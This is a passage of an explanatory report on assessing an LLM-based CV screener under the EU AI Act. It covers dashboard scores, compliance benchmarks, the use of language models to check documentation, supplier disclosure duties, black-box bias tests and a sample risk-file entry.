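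The most prominent number on the dashboard is the **Trust Factor**, a weighted average of four requirements. With each score between 0 and 1, and higher scores better, it is

Trust Factor = 100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness)

The colour bands change at 40 and 70. Quériaux and colleagues tested four small open models, all of them fairly old by late 2026:

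| Model | Cyber resilience | Toxicity | Privacy | Robustness | Trust Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 58.9 |

The privacy score is the same for every model because the test scans 230 invented banking documents and never involves the model. The robustness score is also the same because the test needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which the bank's set-up did not supply, so VERA used a simpler check that gave every model full marks.

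These two scores add 100 × (0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000) = 34.6 points to each total, more than half of every model's Trust Factor. If the average included only the two scores that depend on the model, Qwen2.5's Trust Factor would fall from 58.9 to 40.6, barely above the lowest band.

A provider worried about name bias has another reason to look beyond the Trust Factor, which gives fairness no weight. The four runs also did not include the fairness and stereotype tests. Quériaux and colleagues call the number a navigational summary, not a verdict, and none of the four runs was used in a release decision. But a busy manager may well read "67, orange" as a judgement about the whole model.

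The researchers also tested whether people read results better in the VERA dashboard than in the raw files. Ten people answered six questions each way. They got 27 of 60 right from the raw files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but that difference was not statistically significant. They did worse with the dashboard at counting how many benchmarks had run, because it groups them. Only five of nine people could start a test without help.

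All ten participants used the raw files before the tool, so practice may explain part of the gain. Nine were AI researchers, and the tenth got one answer in six right whether using the raw files or the tool. The study therefore provides little evidence of whether the tool helps the compliance staff and managers the bank built it for.

Two features of VERA are worth copying, even in a spreadsheet. VERA records which run produced each result, and it marks any result from a substitute test. The bank added that mark after a reviewer mistook a substitute score for a normal one.

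### When a benchmark score is evidence about a system

COMPL-AI, the source of VERA's categories, was the first attempt to connect the whole Act to benchmarks for language models. In 2024 Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on twelve models. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84 out of 1, and no model did well on fairness.

They tested each model without the prompt, filters and software that a provider adds. For Article 9, they summarised their other tests as an overview of general risks. This can help a provider list hazards, but Article 9 is about a particular system in its intended use. The summary cannot show, for example, how often a screener rejects a suitable applicant or whether a recruiter would notice.

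A fairness benchmark can reveal little about a product. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. One of the tests behind that score measured whether a person's sex influenced the model's judgement of their income, and another compared its recommendations to different groups. A lender could not have learned from either test about the lower approvals and unanswered prompts for Black applicants that Bowen and colleagues found with these models in their mortgage experiment.

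A perfect score can be equally uninformative. All twelve models got full marks for protecting personal data because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them.

A benchmark score is good evidence about a system if the test used the same model version and settings, the task resembles the real one, and a failure in the test would also be a failure in use. For a CV screener, a general-knowledge test whose questions contain typing errors meets the last two conditions poorly. The result may still help the provider choose between two models, which is a design decision under Article 9(5).

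Poor benchmark scores matter more than good ones. If a published benchmark reveals gender stereotypes in a model, that risk is known under Article 9(2)(a), whereas a provider must still test its own product even if the model scores well.

Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that nobody should give its results legal force. A later press release, however, Business Wire's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, presented low scores for cybersecurity and bias as gaps in compliance, although no benchmark score can establish whether a model complies with the Act.

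The benchmarks have also changed. The project page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a rebuilt second version with harder tests and a plan to cover the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. For multiple-choice questions, the new version scores the model's written answer instead of using token probabilities. The page warns against comparing scores from the two versions, even on the same benchmark. A provider that sees a drop after a model update should first check whether the test has also changed.

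### Can a language model check the file?

A provider with 488 answers to review might use a language model to do it. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, including hiring and credit tools, and steered about two thirds of them towards a breach of the Act. Six people with legal training then rated how likely the excerpts were to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with three ratings for each excerpt.

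Ten language models did the same task. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was too generous, rating 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and 1.7% below it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its ratings matched the experts' less well overall. Newer models have since replaced all ten and may do better.

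The experts often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.651 out of 1, and the largest split concerned Article 9. For one excerpt about a credit-scoring system, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as completely right, even though one expert thought compliance very unlikely. A model's score measures how closely its answers match these experts' reading of the Act in September 2025, before the Omnibus and the draft standard on risk management, not whether a court would agree.

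The models also checked only documents, so they could detect that a file contains no threshold, but not that the test it describes never took place. Marino and colleagues add that developers might word their documentation to get a better assessment from the model that checks it. A provider can sensibly use a model to look for gaps in a draft, but a person should compare the file with the stored test runs.

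### What the model supplier has to disclose

Some of the HR-RAI questions have no good answer when the model comes from another company. One is whether the provider can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts other companies carry out. If the model is closed, the provider cannot see all of it.

Annex XII of the Act lists what a model's supplier must tell companies that build on the model, and Annex XI lists what the supplier must document for the AI Office and national authorities.

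| Information about the model | Provider of the screener | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable uses | Yes | Yes |
| How the model works with other software | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| How the supplier looked for bias in the data | No | Yes |
| Results of the supplier's evaluations | Not required by the list | Yes |

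The HR-RAI researchers conclude that the provider is legally responsible for a system but lacks the information needed to assess it. The Act gives the provider grounds to request more. According to Springlex's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* (2024), the supplier's documentation must contain "at least" the listed items. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give the provider a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A supplier that knows its model marks down foreign names would be unlikely to meet that requirement by sending only a list of file formats. But the same article protects trade secrets, and the Act doesn't specify which limitations a supplier may withhold on that basis.

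The voluntary **Code of Practice** for general-purpose models adds a standard form for this documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* finds that the form largely keeps to the two annexes and does not close the gap. Suppliers that sign the code also promise to give the AI Office further information on request, including when a national authority needs it to assess a high-risk system built on the model. An authority may therefore use documents about the model that a screener's provider has never seen to assess that screener.

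The written agreement under Article 25(4) is the provider's best chance to learn more. The Omnibus added the words "AI model" to the paragraph, so model suppliers clearly have to make such agreements, but what the agreements must contain is still unsettled. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the Act requires only what reflects the generally acknowledged state of the art and enables the provider to comply. He sees this flexibility as an advantage but warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk products if they find the duty uncertain or excessive.

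Trade secrets are also likely to cause disputes here. The clause that protects them in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 but not to paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting mistake, because paragraph 3 does not require anyone to share information. Recital 88 supports protecting suppliers' secrets, so a provider should not rely on the omission.

It may also be hard to find the right company to sign. Schnurr describes firms that rent a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the company that made it. The cloud service can promise only information that it has or can obtain. With an open model, Article 25(4) still applies, but a small firm that downloads the model may never have contact with its maker.

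The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, but had not done so when the HR-RAI paper appeared. Until it does, firms can start from private templates such as SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which has sections on accuracy and robustness, logs and corrective action. For a CV screener, the most useful things a supplier can promise are dated model versions, notice of changes to the model and its filters, the results of its own bias tests, permission to test the model, and help investigating incidents.

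### Tests that need no inside access

The information gap hinders testing less than it hinders explaining the results. Even a complete description of the training data would not show whether the finished screener invites fewer people with foreign names, but the provider can find that out by sending it CVs.

| Test | What the provider needs |
|---|---|
| Name swaps, identical reruns, typing errors, rewording, changed order of CVs | The ability to send inputs and read the answers |
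| Invitation rates or errors by group | The same, plus each applicant's group; for errors, also the right decisions |
| Comparison of an old and a new model | Access to both versions at the same time |
| How close the model came to a different answer | Token probabilities, which a supplier or the provider's own software may not supply |
| Locating or neutralising signs of race inside the model | The model's weights and internal calculations |
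| Bias in the training data | The data, which Guldimann and colleagues lacked for all twelve models |

HR-RAI's examples list benchmark results and tests for changes after a model update only under open models, which is too cautious because a provider can run both on a closed model. Guldimann and colleagues tested three closed models, mostly through the suppliers' ordinary interfaces.

Without inside access, the provider can measure a bias but may not find its cause, so it has to try different fixes and test each one. It also can't tell whether a public benchmark was part of the training data, in which case the model may have memorised the answers. New, unpublished CVs are safer for testing for that reason.

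### A sample entry in the risk file

The entry below, for an imaginary CV screener that handles 20,000 applications a year, would go into the draft standard's risk management file. Most of the rows draw on HR-RAI's questions, and the test-run record follows VERA's example. The owner is an addition, because none of HR-RAI's Article 9 questions covers who is responsible for a risk.

The entry includes both the failed test and the successful one. It also reports identical reruns, because once the software removes the names, any remaining changes must come from random variation or a name it missed.

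| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | The screener gives the same CV a different result when only the name changes. A suitable applicant may lose an interview because of presumed gender or ethnic origin. |
| **Test** | 1,000 different CVs, each under two names, through the complete product with customers' real job adverts. Each CV also runs twice unchanged. Plan dated 10 January 2028; run 14 on 24 January. The file holds the model version, prompt, settings, CVs and raw answers. |
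| **Limit** | Changing the name alters no more than 1% of decisions, shown with 95% confidence. This allows at most four changes in 1,000 pairs. |
| **Result** | Failed: 100 decisions changed, 62 in favour of list A and 38 in favour of list B. Identical reruns changed four. |
| **Measure** | The software removes names from the CV, email address and references before scoring. Run 15, with 1,000 new CVs and the same limit: three changes. Passed; the upper bound is about 0.8%. |
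| **Residual risk** | At most about 155 changed decisions a year. The rate is no higher than for identical reruns, so the name probably no longer matters. Schools, clubs and career gaps can still reveal origin or gender; entries 8 and 9 cover them. Recruiters also check candidates just below the cut-off. Accepted on 2 February 2028, with reasons attached. |
| **Missing information** | The supplier has not explained how it tests for name bias. The provider requested this on 12 January under the Article 25(4) agreement. |
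| **Owner** | The head of product, by name. A compliance officer who did not build the screener checks the evidence. |
| **Trigger for retesting** | A new model version, prompt or language; a new kind of employer text; an alarm from monitoring; a credible complaint. Otherwise every six months. |
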